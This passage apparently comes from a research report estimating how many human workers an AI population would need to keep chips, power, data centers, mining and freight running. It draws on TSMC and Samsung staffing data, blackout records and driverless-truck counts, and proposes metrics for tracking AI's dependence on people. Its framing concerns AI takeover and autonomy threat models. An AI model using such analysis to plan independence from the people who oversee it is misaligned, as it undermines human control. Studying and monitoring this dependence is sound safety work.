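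The estimate ranges from about 3 million to 38 million jobs. Cotra's guess of tens of millions falls in the upper part of that range, but this is only weak support, because the estimate reaches tens of millions only if both of the high case's doublings are about right. The units also differ slightly, because the estimate counts jobs rather than people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2018) explains that someone with two jobs can appear twice in its main survey of employers, which counts jobs, but not in its household survey, which counts people.

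International data could replace some of these assumptions. The OECD's *Trade in employment* database estimates how many jobs in each country depend on demand from abroad. We would need such estimates to trace an American data center's suppliers in Taiwan or Korea. But the database divides the economy into only 45 industries, so chip factories share a category with other electronics makers, and its figures cover 1995 to 2020, before the current boom.

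A larger problem is that nearly all of the 6.2 million jobs come from this year's purchases and building work. Keeping the existing systems powered accounts for only about 170,000, not counting the data centers' own technicians. Replacing worn-out equipment would take more people. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital spending to date at over $2 trillion. If 60% of that bought computing equipment, and the equipment lasts five to seven years, as AI Impacts estimates for GPUs, replacing it would cost about $170–240 billion a year and support 1.2–1.6 million jobs. These figures are probably too high, since some of the $2 trillion went on equipment the companies have already retired or on things unrelated to AI. Even the upper figure is only about a quarter of the 6.2 million.

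Publishing the full count every year could therefore show the trend backwards. The companies' spending has nearly tripled in two years, so the calculated number of jobs would nearly triple too, even if every fab and data center had cut its staff per chip by a third. To show whether AI is becoming less dependent on people, the count has to be for a fixed amount of computing.

Lee also speaks of tens of millions, but for a society in which an AI directs all the work. If that society also had millions of robots, he does not know whether the remaining workers would number in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He and Cotra can both be right about tens of millions, because even with an AI in charge, people would still have to log forests, climb telephone poles and pull fiber through crawl spaces.

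### Why present jobs are not the minimum

The input-output method counts everyone who works in the chain now, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters whom a fab could do without for a long time. Where wages are low, companies also hire technicians for work that fewer people with better machines could do. If the chip plant in the invented economy could manage with 1.2 workers per unit of output instead of 2, and the power company with 2 instead of 5, then 100 units of chips would require about 162 workers instead of 303. National tables don't include these lower staffing figures for the real chain.

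For a smaller AI population, the method instead underestimates the required workforce, because it assumes that half the output needs half the workers. A power plant, for example, needs someone in the control room all night even at half power.

The tables also combine companies that differ greatly in how hard they are to replace. The US industry category that includes makers of chip-making equipment also includes makers of sawmill and food-processing machinery. If three people in the invented economy ground a lens that every chip plant needed and nobody else could make, they would raise the total from 303 to 306. They would be about 1% of the workforce, but production would stop without them. Measuring their output in dollars would not help, since the lens might be cheap. Baqaee and Farhi found the same problem on a larger scale with electricity and Walmart. Anyone who publishes a total for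 the required workforce should also list the suppliers that have no substitute and say how long it would take to create one for each.

Tacit knowledge is even harder to find in these data. In the tables, an engineer who knows why one etching machine drifts out of tolerance counts as one job, the same as a janitor. Lee's thought experiment, in which the rest of humanity takes decades to restart the fabs, implies that most of the protection comes from people like the engineer. Collier noted that plans to make more chips in America face a shortage of people with the right training. Lee suspects the main obstacle might be transferring the Taiwanese experts' knowledge, though he said he did not know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

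This is thin evidence for something that matters so much to the estimate. New fabs could provide better evidence. If a company installs the same machines in a second country and gives the new staff every manual, the time they take to match the original plant's output is a rough measure of what the manuals left out. If AI systems learned that missing knowledge, the time should shrink, even if the number of people in the chain stayed the same.

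### Closure

Engineers studied a closely related problem in 1980, when a NASA summer study designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) uses the term "closure" for how far such a system can supply its own needs. If we took the factory apart and found even one component that it could not make, it would lack full parts closure and could not copy itself without help. The study distinguishes three requirements:

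- Matter closure: the system can obtain and shape all the materials it needs.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough power, in the right form.
- Information closure: it can direct and control all the work.

The system also has to make enough of every part, and make it fast enough.

An input-output count measures how much of the whole economy serves AI, while a closure analysis starts with a small set of machines and identifies what is missing. Closure analysis partly answers Collier, because the designers never have to separate their factory from the rest of the economy. They add a machine for each missing part, then check what the new machine needs, and continue until nothing is missing or they run out of ideas. According to the study, the list of parts is finite if making each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part, and endless otherwise. The total in the invented economy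 is finite for a similar reason, since making one unit of chips uses up only 0.01 units of chips through the power company.

Earlier work on manufacturing in space had concluded that 90–96% closure was attainable in particular applications that did not involve a factory copying itself. Engineers called the remaining 4–10%, which Earth would have to supply, "vitamin parts." Their examples were light, hard-to-make items such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics.

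The factory would have to process far more lunar soil to obtain the last few percent of the elements it needed. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated that 2 to 14 tons of soil per ton of the factory's own structure would provide more than 90% of the necessary chemical elements, by mass. Obtaining all of them would take 45 tons for a factory designed to use only 18 elements, and 2,984 tons for one that used 84 elements in the proportions that American industry did. They concluded that it might be more economical to settle for 90–95% and import the rest.

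The gap between 45 and 2,984 tons also suggests that today's economy is a poor guide to the smallest chain that could sustain AI. A designer who cared only about survival could choose older chips, fewer materials and simpler machines, and might need far fewer people than an input-output table implies. Nobody has designed such a chain in enough detail to count the people it would need. The NASA team did not fully work out that detail for its own factory. According to the study's appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, proving parts closure rigorously would have required listing every part in the 100-ton factory, which the team guessed might contain a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. Compiling such a list could take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system, so the team argued only that full closure was plausible.

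It also treated microelectronics separately, allowing about 7 tons of equipment for making them based on a personal communication. This is a serious gap when applying closure to AI. The lunar factory could import a few kilograms of chips and still make nearly everything else, but an AI population that could not make chips would die out as its hardware failed. Chips weigh so little that the AI production chain could reach 99% closure by mass while people still made every chip.

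## Sector readings: chip fabrication and electricity

A leading chip plant processes wafers with very few people on the production floor, and a solar farm can run for weeks with nobody on site. Both still depend on people to repair, adjust and restart them. The extent of this dependence is hard for outsiders to measure, because chipmakers publish headcounts but not repair logs, and nobody has tested how long a large power grid would run unstaffed.

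### How a wafer becomes a chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Machines coat the wafer with thin films, print patterns on it with light, etch the patterns into the films, and clean and measure the result. They repeat this through hundreds of steps, which can take months.

In leading fabs, an automated transport system carries wafers between machines, and software decides which batch each machine takes next. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, says in its 2025 annual report that it is extending the transport system to connect separate fab areas and has added AI to the scheduling software. According to TSMC's *Agile and Intelligent Operations*, the transport system already connects several very large fabs. Packaging, which joins finished chips to one another and to memory, is at an earlier stage of automation. TSMC has developed a new carrier for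 moving wafers in packaging plants and is still extending its manufacturing software to them from the fabs.

| Stage | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of wafers, gases and chemicals | Feed gases and liquids to the production machines | Make, test and deliver the materials; maintain the supply systems |
| Transport and scheduling | Carry wafers and choose their order | Fix stuck equipment; set priorities |
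| Processing | Run each step from a stored recipe | Write and adjust the recipes |
| Inspection | Measure wafers and sort familiar defects | Find the causes of unfamiliar ones |
| Maintenance | Detect faults and predict some of them | Clean machines, replace parts, recalibrate |
| Recovery after a fault or power cut | Stop safely | Check and restart machines; decide which wafers to scrap |

The workers in the first row mostly work for other companies. TSMC lists five main suppliers for each of five groups of materials, and most of its chemical suppliers have put their new operations near its main fabs.

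### Why an empty floor still needs thousands of people

Suppose a fab has 1,000 machines, and each needs a repair once every ten days. That makes 100 repairs a day. If each takes two technicians six hours, the work adds up to 1,200 hours a day, or 50 people on the floor at any moment. A visitor would see one person for every 20 machines. But a technician who works eight-hour shifts on 230 days a year averages about five hours per calendar day, so the fab would have to employ about 240 technicians for repairs alone.

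Technicians are also a minority of the staff. At the end of 2025, TSMC had 90,557 employees, of whom 24,917 were technicians and 44,690 were professionals, a category that includes its engineers. The rest were managers, assistant engineers and clerical staff. When a machine drifts out of tolerance, a technician may be able to reset it, but an engineer has to work out why it drifted and whether the wafers it has already processed are usable.

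Much of this work is unrelated to maintaining current production. In 2025, TSMC used 305 process technologies to make 12,682 products for 534 customers, and it spent 6.5% of its revenue on research and development. An AI replacing only its own worn-out chips could make one or two products on one process, and would need far fewer engineers. But TSMC's headcount excludes the equipment makers' engineers who work in its fabs and the more than 1,800 outside guards it uses for information security alone.

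Cotra and Lee disagreed about how soon AI could learn what fab workers know. TSMC's report contains some evidence. Between 2013 and 2025, its staff registered 656,387 trade secrets in an internal system, and the company is using simple programming tools to turn years of manufacturing experience into standard procedures. Knowledge that was once in engineers' heads is therefore becoming text and software, which AI systems could learn from. We can't tell how much remains unwritten. TSMC still gives each employee an average of 90 hours of training a year, which suggests that reading the files is not enough. The company has also given remote teams wearable devices to help them work together. Similar equipment could let an AI direct untrained people, as Cotra imagines.

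### Workers per wafer

TSMC's figures are good enough to calculate how many people it employs per wafer shipped. The headcounts below are year-end figures, and the wafer numbers come from TSMC's letter to shareholders and its capacity plan. TSMC reports wafers of all sizes as 12-inch equivalents.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers shipped | 12.9 million | 15.0 million | +16% |
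| Annual capacity | 16–17 million | 17–18 million | about +6% |
| All employees | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| Employees per 100,000 wafers shipped | 650 | 604 | −7% |
| Technicians per 100,000 wafers shipped | 189 | 166 | −12% |

The 12% fall in technicians per wafer shipped from 2024 to 2025 probably came mostly from TSMC using more of its spare capacity, not from automation. Idle machines still need some maintenance, so a busier fab gets more wafers from the same staff. Technicians per wafer of capacity, calculated from the middle of each range, fell by only about 4%.

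TSMC's number of employees per wafer rose by about a third between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 it had 56,831 employees and shipped 12.4 million wafers, or about 458 employees per 100,000 wafers. By 2025 TSMC was building fabs on three continents, and its newer chips need more processing steps. Those chips also do much more computing, so the number of employees per unit of computing has almost certainly fallen. That second ratio matters for sustaining a fixed AI population, but better chip designs can lower it even if a fab needs just as many people to stay open.

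Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to hire 8,000 workers in 2026* (2026) reports that TSMC wants 8,000 recruits to meet its expansion needs, so the company is not planning for a smaller workforce. Even a falling headcount would not prove that a chipmaker was automating. Intel planned to cut its core workforce from about 99,500 at the end of 2024 to about 75,000 a year later, but it did so to reduce costs after heavy losses.

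### Samsung's labor dispute

The closest thing to a test of a fab without its workers came on the night of April 23, 2026, when many Samsung workers attended a rally for higher pay and then skipped the shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. According to Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026), the union said production fell 58% for foundry chips, which Samsung makes to other companies' designs, and 18% for memory chips.

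Wccftech's *Samsung Braces For Unprecedented Chaos After Union Rally* attributes the difference to the memory fabs being highly mechanized, while the foundry lines use more labor. If so, that night's output losses would roughly measure how far automation had reduced each business's need for people. But the foundry workers may also have been more likely to join the protest. A 58% fall in output would be roughly proportional to the missing staff if 60% of the night shift was absent, but if only 20% was absent, each absence reduced output by far more. We can't tell which happened without attendance figures for each line.

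The production figures are also an indirect measure of output. TrendForce explains that they refer to wafer transfers, an internal count of wafers moving through the plant, which fell by 74.3% on one foundry line. A wafer delayed overnight may still become a good chip. The union also had a reason to publicize large losses. Even so, the sharp fall in transfers within a single shift is useful evidence that a fab with automated transport still depends on its staff.

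A longer test nearly followed when the union planned an 18-day strike from May 21. Samsung began what the industry calls a warm-down, feeding fewer new wafers into some lines and slowing the work. Financial News' *Some Production Lines Begin 'Warm-Down' Ahead of Strike* (2026) explains that this reduces the risk of damaging wafers and equipment. A fab would therefore look less dependent on people in an announced strike than it is, because if everyone left without warning, it would be full of half-finished wafers.

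Samsung told the union it needed 7,087 people each day during the strike, 2,396 for safety and 4,691 to prevent damage to wafers and equipment. This is a rare published estimate of a fab operator's minimum staffing. It covers only protecting the plants and the product, so normal production could require more people. But Samsung also had a reason to choose a high number, because it was asking a court to restrict the strike.

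The court largely agreed with Samsung. Financial News' *Although Samsung Electronics Won the Ruling, the Fire Still Smolders* (2026) reports that the court ordered usual staffing for fire protection, exhaust and drainage systems, and for work on wafers, but did not set a number. The union's lawyers argued that "usual" could mean weekend or holiday staffing, which would be fewer than 7,000 people. Comparing weekend and weekday staffing may be a way to measure a fab's dependence on workers without a strike. If a fab processes as many wafers on a Sunday as on a Wednesday but with fewer people, it can do without the additional Wednesday workers for at least a day.

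Outsiders' estimates of the damage differed widely. A JPMorgan analyst cited by Fortune (2026) estimated that 18 days of reduced production would cost a little over 4 trillion won in revenue, or roughly 0.2 trillion a day. The industry observers in Financial News spoke of trillions of won a day. These estimates were never tested, because workers averted the strike by approving a pay deal in late May (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*).

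### Repairs and recovery

Some of the people who keep a fab running work for the companies that built its machines. ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, has 44,027 employees, according to Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)*, and some of them install and service machines at customers' fabs.

Samsung is trying to reduce visits to its fabs by suppliers' technicians. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) describes a platform that shares live fab data with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers. Some equipment was too sensitive to send out for repair, so the supplier had to send a technician. With live data, the supplier can diagnose the fault remotely. This should shorten stoppages, but people still do the diagnostic work at the supplier's offices.

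Saleem also reports that Samsung is aiming for fully unmanned fabs by 2030, and presents this as a way to weaken the union. Samsung (2026) describes its goal less dramatically, as converting all its manufacturing to "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030 and creating an "autonomous production environment". A factory could meet that description and still have a large repair crew.

In March 2026, Samsung showed a video of the repair work it wants to automate. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026), a mobile robot brings parts to a faulty machine, and a humanoid robot takes them and inspects the machine. A Samsung executive said the wider system, in which AI agents diagnose faults and start the response, cuts recovery time to about a third. If so, the fab would lose less output to each fault, but it might need a technician just as often. The same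 is true of the predictive maintenance that NVIDIA is developing with Samsung. If software correctly predicts a pump failure, the fab can schedule the repair for a convenient time, but someone still has to replace the pump.

Recovery from a large disturbance takes many more people. An earthquake can stop machines in the middle of a step, and staff must then inspect and recalibrate them. After Taiwan's earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working again within ten hours. It is now developing a system to protect its automated transport from earthquakes and speed up recovery. Ordinary production data would show little of this need for extra staff, since a fab could go years between large earthquakes.

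In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training*, Mark da Silva of SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, argues that fabs will always need some people. He spoke before Samsung announced its plan, and "always" is hard to defend given how quickly AI is improving. He argues more convincingly that the whole industry is unlikely to become autonomous at the same time, because many fabs still make chips on decades-old processes, with equipment that may not support the newest automation. AI data centers also use these older chips, in power supplies and cooling controls, so fully automating TSMC would not be enough to supply them without human workers.

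### What to track in chip plants

The best regular measure would be hours of human maintenance per 1,000 wafers, including contractors, visiting engineers and remote support. Fab operators have the shift records and equipment makers have the service logs, but neither publishes them. Until they do, TSMC's annual count of technicians per wafer of capacity is a reasonable substitute, though it excludes everyone outside the company.

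The other useful measure is the smallest crew that has kept a fab at normal output for at least a full shift, and how long it did so. Operators could find this in their weekend and holiday records without running an experiment. The crew size would still be higher than the true minimum, because no company staffs a fab as thinly as it could.

Neither measure has five years of public data. The available evidence suggests dependence on people has changed little since 2020. Leading fabs had already automated most of their wafer transport by then, TSMC now employs more people per wafer, and robotic repair is mostly still at the planning stage.

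### Power plants

Electricity differs from chipmaking in that some plants already run for long periods with nobody there.

| Type of plant | Typical staff on site | Work that people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | Often none, with one control room for many sites | Clear debris, inspect dams, repair turbines |
| Solar, wind and batteries | Usually none | Replace failed electronics, service turbines, investigate faults |
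| Gas | None at some small plants, a few dozen employees at many large ones | Run and overhaul turbines |
| Coal | Often 100 employees or more | Move coal, remove ash, repair boilers |
| Nuclear | Roughly 500–800 employees at a US plant | Operate the reactor, maintain and test safety systems, refuel |

A power plant may still need workers to use the fuel it has on site. A coal plant may have a pile that would last for weeks, but workers with bulldozers push the coal onto conveyors, and the bunkers that feed the boilers usually hold about a day's supply or less. A gas plant has no pile to manage, but it needs pressure in a pipeline that other people maintain.

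US nuclear reactors refuel only every 18 to 24 months, so an unattended plant would not immediately run short of fuel. People are present partly because US rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running, and at least four licensed staff on each shift at a plant with one running reactor. A reactor might run for some time if all the staff left, but its protection systems would shut it down automatically if certain readings left their normal range, and it would then stay off until people restarted it. Automation that makes a plant safer can therefore shorten the time it runs unattended.

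Operating power plants is a small part of the electricity sector's work. A one-gigawatt reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so a staff of 500–800 comes to 60–100 people per terawatt-hour. The earlier estimate for the whole sector was a world average of about 730. Many of the sector's other workers build new plants or maintain the lines that carry power to customers.

### The grid

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, and machines do most of the balancing. Automatic controls adjust generators within seconds, and in much of the United States software sends plants new instructions every five minutes. Control room operators plan for maintenance, watch for trouble and decide how to respond to unexpected events.

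An accident in August 2003 gives some idea of how long a stressed grid can run without human operators. The alarm software at an Ohio utility failed, and its operators did not realize they were losing track of the system. Several power lines then failed. About two hours after the alarms stopped, a blackout spread across parts of the United States and Canada and cut off around 50 million people. Because the operators were still at their desks, the accident is only a rough guide to what would happen if they were absent. Demand was also heavy that summer afternoon, and the same grid might have run much longer on a mild night.

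An unattended grid would also have trouble recovering from its first collapse. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, operators restarted plants in stages, with help from connections to France and Morocco. Spain took about 16 hours to restore its transmission network. Repairing physical damage takes many more people. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, tens of thousands of workers came from across the United States and Canada to rebuild lines.

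Pandemic plans are the best evidence of which electricity workers companies consider indispensable. In the 2000s, US government planners told businesses to prepare for up to 40% of their staff to be absent at a pandemic's peak. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, New York's grid operator housed a few dozen control-room staff at its two control centers to keep them from catching the virus. US nuclear regulators let plants that asked for an exemption raise the weekly work limit from 72 to 86 hours. Both measures protected a small group of specialists whom the companies could not quickly replace.

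The power stayed on, but that is weak evidence that the grid could run without people. Nobody planned for all workers to be absent. Office staff kept working from home, repair crews kept going out, and companies postponed some maintenance that they later had to do.

No one has measured how long supply would last in that case. A large grid that relies on coal and nuclear plants would probably start to fail within hours or days, as coal bunkers emptied and protection systems switched plants off. A small network with plenty of hydroelectric power might last for weeks or longer, until a storm or a broken part stopped it. These are guesses based on how the equipment works, and the range is wide because the outcome depends heavily on the weather and the first few faults.

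### Data centers

Data centers need few people per unit of computing, and there is better evidence about how they run unattended. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel cylinder and sank it off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Nobody touched the servers for two years, and they failed at about an eighth the rate of similar servers on land, perhaps because the cylinder held dry nitrogen and nobody bumped into them. The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary servers can survive for years without maintenance, but their power came through a cable from shore and seawater provided much of the cooling.

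AI hardware is more demanding. In 2024 Meta published a log of 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. There were 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, and software handled all but three without significant manual work. This is a very low rate of human intervention, but it only counts work needed to keep the training going, not the replacement of broken parts. The software could replace a failed machine with a spare, but without repairs the spares would slowly run out.

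Power and cooling would usually fail sooner. If the grid goes down, batteries keep the servers running for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and a typical site stores enough fuel for a day or two. The densest AI servers use liquid cooling, which adds pumps, filters and seals that need maintenance. If a pump stops, the chips have to slow down or switch off within minutes to avoid overheating. In most places, a data center could run unattended until about a day or two after the local grid fails.

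### What to track in electricity

A useful measure for grids would be the number of manual control-room actions and emergency repairs per terawatt-hour. Grid operators and utilities log both, and regulators could require them to report totals without revealing anything about particular sites. As with driverless trucks, the totals would have to separate routine actions from those that prevented a stoppage.

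The share of electricity from plants without permanent staff is easier to obtain. Plant owners know their staffing, and national statistics on generation by type give a rough estimate. The share has clearly risen, as wind and solar grew from about 10% of the world's electricity in 2021 to about 15% in 2024. The measure can still mislead, because a wind farm with nobody on site may depend on technicians who drive between dozens of farms.

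Grids as a whole have probably changed much less. They still need people to repair lines and restart the grid after a blackout. The IEA found that energy employment rose by more than 5 million between 2019 and 2024, led by the power sector, although much of that growth was in construction. For data centers, the equivalent measure is the number of repair visits per 1,000 servers per year, which the large cloud companies record but do not publish.

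## Sector readings: mining and freight

Fabs and power plants depend on mines for materials and on freight to deliver them. Mining companies in Western Australia began using driverless trucks in the late 2000s, so mining gives unusually good evidence of what happens to a workforce when software takes over a whole job. Driverless freight has barely begun on public roads and at sea.

### From ore to metal

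The copper in a data center's wiring usually begins as rock in an open pit, less than 1% of which is copper.

| Step | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling | Drill holes without an operator on board, at some mines | Plan the pattern, change bits, free stuck drills |
| Blasting | Mix and pump explosives | Charge the holes, check for misfires |
| Loading | Little without an operator | Run the excavators |
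| Haulage | Drive the trucks, at a minority of large mines | Refuel, inspect and recover trucks; maintain roads |
| Crushing and grinding | Run continuously under computer control | Clear blockages, replace worn liners |
| Refining | Regulate temperatures and flows | Take samples, tap and reline furnaces |
| Maintenance | Predict some failures | Make nearly all the repairs |

Mines automated haulage first because trucks repeat the same routes in a closed area, as Evans explains in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. Bulldozers do less predictable work, and *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) notes that mines have automated them less often.

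Most people at a large mine don't work in the pit. The US mine safety regulator's *Preliminary Report of Accident* (2026), on a worker's death in July 2026 at the Morenci copper mine in Arizona, lists 3,931 employees there. It appears to place 656 in the open pit, 657 in the mill and 2,618 in other jobs. If so, automating every vehicle in the pit would affect at most about a sixth of the workforce.

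### How many trucks are driverless

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026. The trade publication Mining Technology gives GlobalData's figures for the two previous years.

| July | World | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
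| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

In 2025, Mining Technology forecast that the total would reach almost 5,000 by the end of 2030, but it passed that number within a year. Anyone who relied on the forecast would have greatly overestimated how much time was left. But nearly all of the growth was in China. Elsewhere, the total rose by only 6% in the last year, which looks much more like the slow spread Lee expects of physical technology.

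The count is also an imperfect measure of dependence. It includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers. Chinese coal mines often use trucks that carry less than 100 tonnes, while the largest Australian ones carry about 300, so fleets of equal size can move very different amounts of rock. Suppliers count even more loosely. The Chinese company CiDi reports more than 1,900 driverless trucks, but Skillings, a mining publication, points out that this is a running total of shipments, not an audited count of trucks at work.

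The Baishihu coal mine had 420 autonomous trucks in 2025, the largest known fleet at a single mine in China. In Australia, more than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara, an iron ore region, are now autonomous. The nearby Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that they have moved more than 500 million tonnes.

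### What the people at these mines do

Rio Tinto supervises its Pilbara trucks from an operations center in Perth, about 1,500 km away. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* reports that the company had one controller for every 25 autonomous trucks when it had about 360 of them, which works out to 14 or 15 controllers on duty. Filling one post day and night takes nearly five full-time employees, so the company would need about 70 controllers in place of roughly 1,700 drivers.

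Driverless trucks save a lot of driving labor, but they reduce a mine's total workforce much less. Greater Nammuldi, the Rio Tinto operation that the BBC visited, had about 400 people on site at any one time and just over 50 driverless trucks. Drivers for those trucks, working two 12-hour shifts, would have added about 100 people, so automating nearly all of the haulage had removed about a fifth of the workforce on site.

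The mine's unattended running time would also be close to zero. Rio Tinto was still waiting for manufacturers to develop excavators and loaders that work without operators, so if everyone left, the trucks would stop after delivering their last loads. Some would stop sooner. Rough roads halted a couple of trucks during the BBC's visit, and wet roads have made others lose traction. Mining Magazine reported that Roy Hill planned to have more than 200 modified support vehicles working among its driverless trucks, or more than two for every truck in the final fleet. Most such vehicles have a human driver.

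### Bagdad, Arizona

The copper company Freeport-McMoRan announced in 2023 that it would convert its Bagdad mine to autonomous trucks, and all 33 were operating by October 2025. According to Inspenet, a trade site, the company had moved 217 drivers to other roles by September 2025 and laid nobody off.

Some of the new work is looking after the trucks. Freeport's advertisement for an *Autonomous Mining Pit Technician I* lists refueling and inspecting them, replacing their data recorders, resetting their systems and escorting people through the driverless zone. A listing for a more senior technician, on the job site Hiring Our Heroes, adds recovering stopped trucks, investigating why they stopped and checking that the software's map still matches the pit. Someone has to keep correcting the map because the mine changes shape every day.

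Total employment fell by about 80, not 217. Freeport-McMoRan (2025) told its community panel in the third quarter of 2025 that Bagdad had about 1,160 employees and 80 vacancies, and that it planned to shrink the workforce by not replacing everyone who left. Two quarters later, Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Connects* (2026) listed 1,080 employees, 160 vacancies and 125 contractors. Vacancies had risen by 80, so the total number of employee positions, filled and vacant, was still about 1,240.

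These figures are weak evidence that the mine needs fewer people. Freeport had struggled to hire and house workers in Bagdad, and it presented automation partly as a way to free drivers for other jobs. At the first count, 33 of the 40 trucks were already driverless, so the comparison leaves out any earlier fall. To measure the full effect, we would need the 2023 headcount, including contractors.

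Reassignment may have delayed larger cuts elsewhere too. Rio Tinto also says nobody has lost a job to automation, but a union coordinator told the BBC that opportunities to move people into other jobs would eventually run out. An Australian skills body cited by Evans projects that the number of truck drivers in mining will fall by more than 10% by 2028.

Dependence can also grow because people forget how to do the work. Sharon Parker, who studies technology and work, compares mine controllers with airline pilots who lost flying skills because of automation. If former drivers lose their driving skills, a mine would suffer more from losing its driverless system. By Cotra's definition, the mine would then be closer to parity, even if the machines had not improved.

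### Driverless and remotely driven

A driverless vehicle controls its own steering and stopping, though a person may monitor it or respond when it signals for guidance. A remotely driven vehicle has a driver somewhere else. Both have an empty cab, but remote driving leaves the number of drivers almost unchanged.

Statistics often combine autonomous and remotely operated machines. Mining Technology reports that almost 300 mines have trucks, loaders or drills that are autonomous, autonomous-ready or "tele-remote", meaning that an operator controls them from a distance. Anyone using that total to estimate the required workforce would count some machines as independent that still need operators.

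Remote driving may still make it easier for AI to replace people. A crane operator in an office already sees the work through cameras and acts through electronic controls, so a sufficiently skilled AI could take over the job without a robot body or other new hardware at the site. Remote drivers are therefore worth recording separately from the people on site.

### Rail, ports and ships

Rio Tinto moves its Pilbara iron ore on AutoHaul, a driverless railway that opened fully in 2019. National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* describes trains 2.4 km long running between 16 mines and two ports. Staff in Perth set the route, and computers drive the train. By 2023 the trains had covered 4.5 million km. The company still kept drivers for shunting and recovering stopped trains.

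During one of those recoveries, a driverless train ran into the back of a broken-down train while workers were repairing the front. The workers got out of the way in time. The accident shows how breakdowns bring people back to a system that normally runs without them. AutoHaul is an easy case for automation, since one company owns the mines, the trains and most of the track. Most freight trains elsewhere still have a driver, and most in the United States have a crew of two.

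Ports can automate much of the container movement inside their gates. The fourth phase of Shanghai's Yangshan port, one of the largest automated terminals, can handle about 6.3 million standard 20-foot containers a year, roughly an eighth of what the whole port of Shanghai handled in 2024. Driverless vehicles carry containers between the quay and the stacks, and operators in a control room supervise the cranes and take over difficult lifts. Dockworkers still do much of the work of securing containers on ships. They fasten steel rods by hand and remove the locks that hold containers together. Crane repairs also need people at the quay. In some ports, labor agreements limit how much of this work employers may automate.

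Ships are far less automated. A large cargo ship typically has a crew of 20 to 25, who steer, keep watch, and repair engines and pumps at sea. The best-known attempt to do without a crew is the *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian electric ship that carries up to 120 containers along a short coastal route. It entered service in 2022 with a crew aboard while its operators tested the autonomous system. Crossing an ocean without a crew is much harder, because a ship with a failed fuel pump may be a week from the nearest technician.

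### Trucks and warehouses

The American company Aurora runs the most prominent driverless service on public highways. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, reports that Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June. American tractor-trailers together drive that far in a little over a minute.

CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says Aurora aims to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, earning about $80 million a year at a little over $2 a mile. To earn that, each truck would have to cover nearly 200,000 miles a year, about as much as two long-haul drivers usually do. Hirschbach, a trucking company, intends to add 500 more trucks in 2027 and 2028. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the firm equipping the trucks aims to reach a rate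 of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026.

FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners have also launched an autonomous trucking service in Texas. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and its rival Kodiak have received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks. The Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the rules that allow such permits repealed.

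A truck described as "driverless" may still have a person in the cab. Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in April 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. The company said the observer did not drive. If so, software did the driving, but someone was still there to deal with a breakdown.

Driverless trucks also need people at each end of the trip to load and unload the trailer, couple it to the truck, refuel the truck, and inspect its brakes and tires. If a tire bursts on the highway, a technician has to drive out and replace it. US rules also required someone to put warning triangles on the road behind a stopped truck until October 2025, when regulators let Aurora use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

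Self-driving truck companies rarely publish how often remote staff have to help. In 2024, before its driverless launch, Aurora reported the share of loads that needed no on-site support, which was about 80% by the middle of the year. Loads that needed only remote help were included in that share, so although it helps estimate how many technicians Aurora needed on the road, it can't be used to estimate how long the trucks would run without remote staff.

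In warehouses, robots are good at moving shelves and sorting packages, while people handle many of the awkward items and much of the loading and repair work. Amazon had more than a million robots by mid-2025 and still employed about 1.5 million people across the company. Parcel warehouses may be a poor guide to the AI production chain, though, because much of the chain's freight travels on pallets, in tanks or as bulk ore, which forklifts, pumps and conveyors can handle more easily than assorted consumer goods.

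### A small task at thousands of sites

Lee's objection to a required workforce of only a few thousand depends on the remaining work being spread across separate places. If machines do 99% of the work on a ship with a crew of 22, the remaining 1% is about a fifth of one person's job. The ship still needs a whole person aboard to do it, because a sailor on another ship can't help.

Suppose site i has wᵢ people on duty, and machines take over a share a of the work at every site. If each site still needs at least one person, the number on duty is

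Σ max(1, (1 − a)wᵢ)

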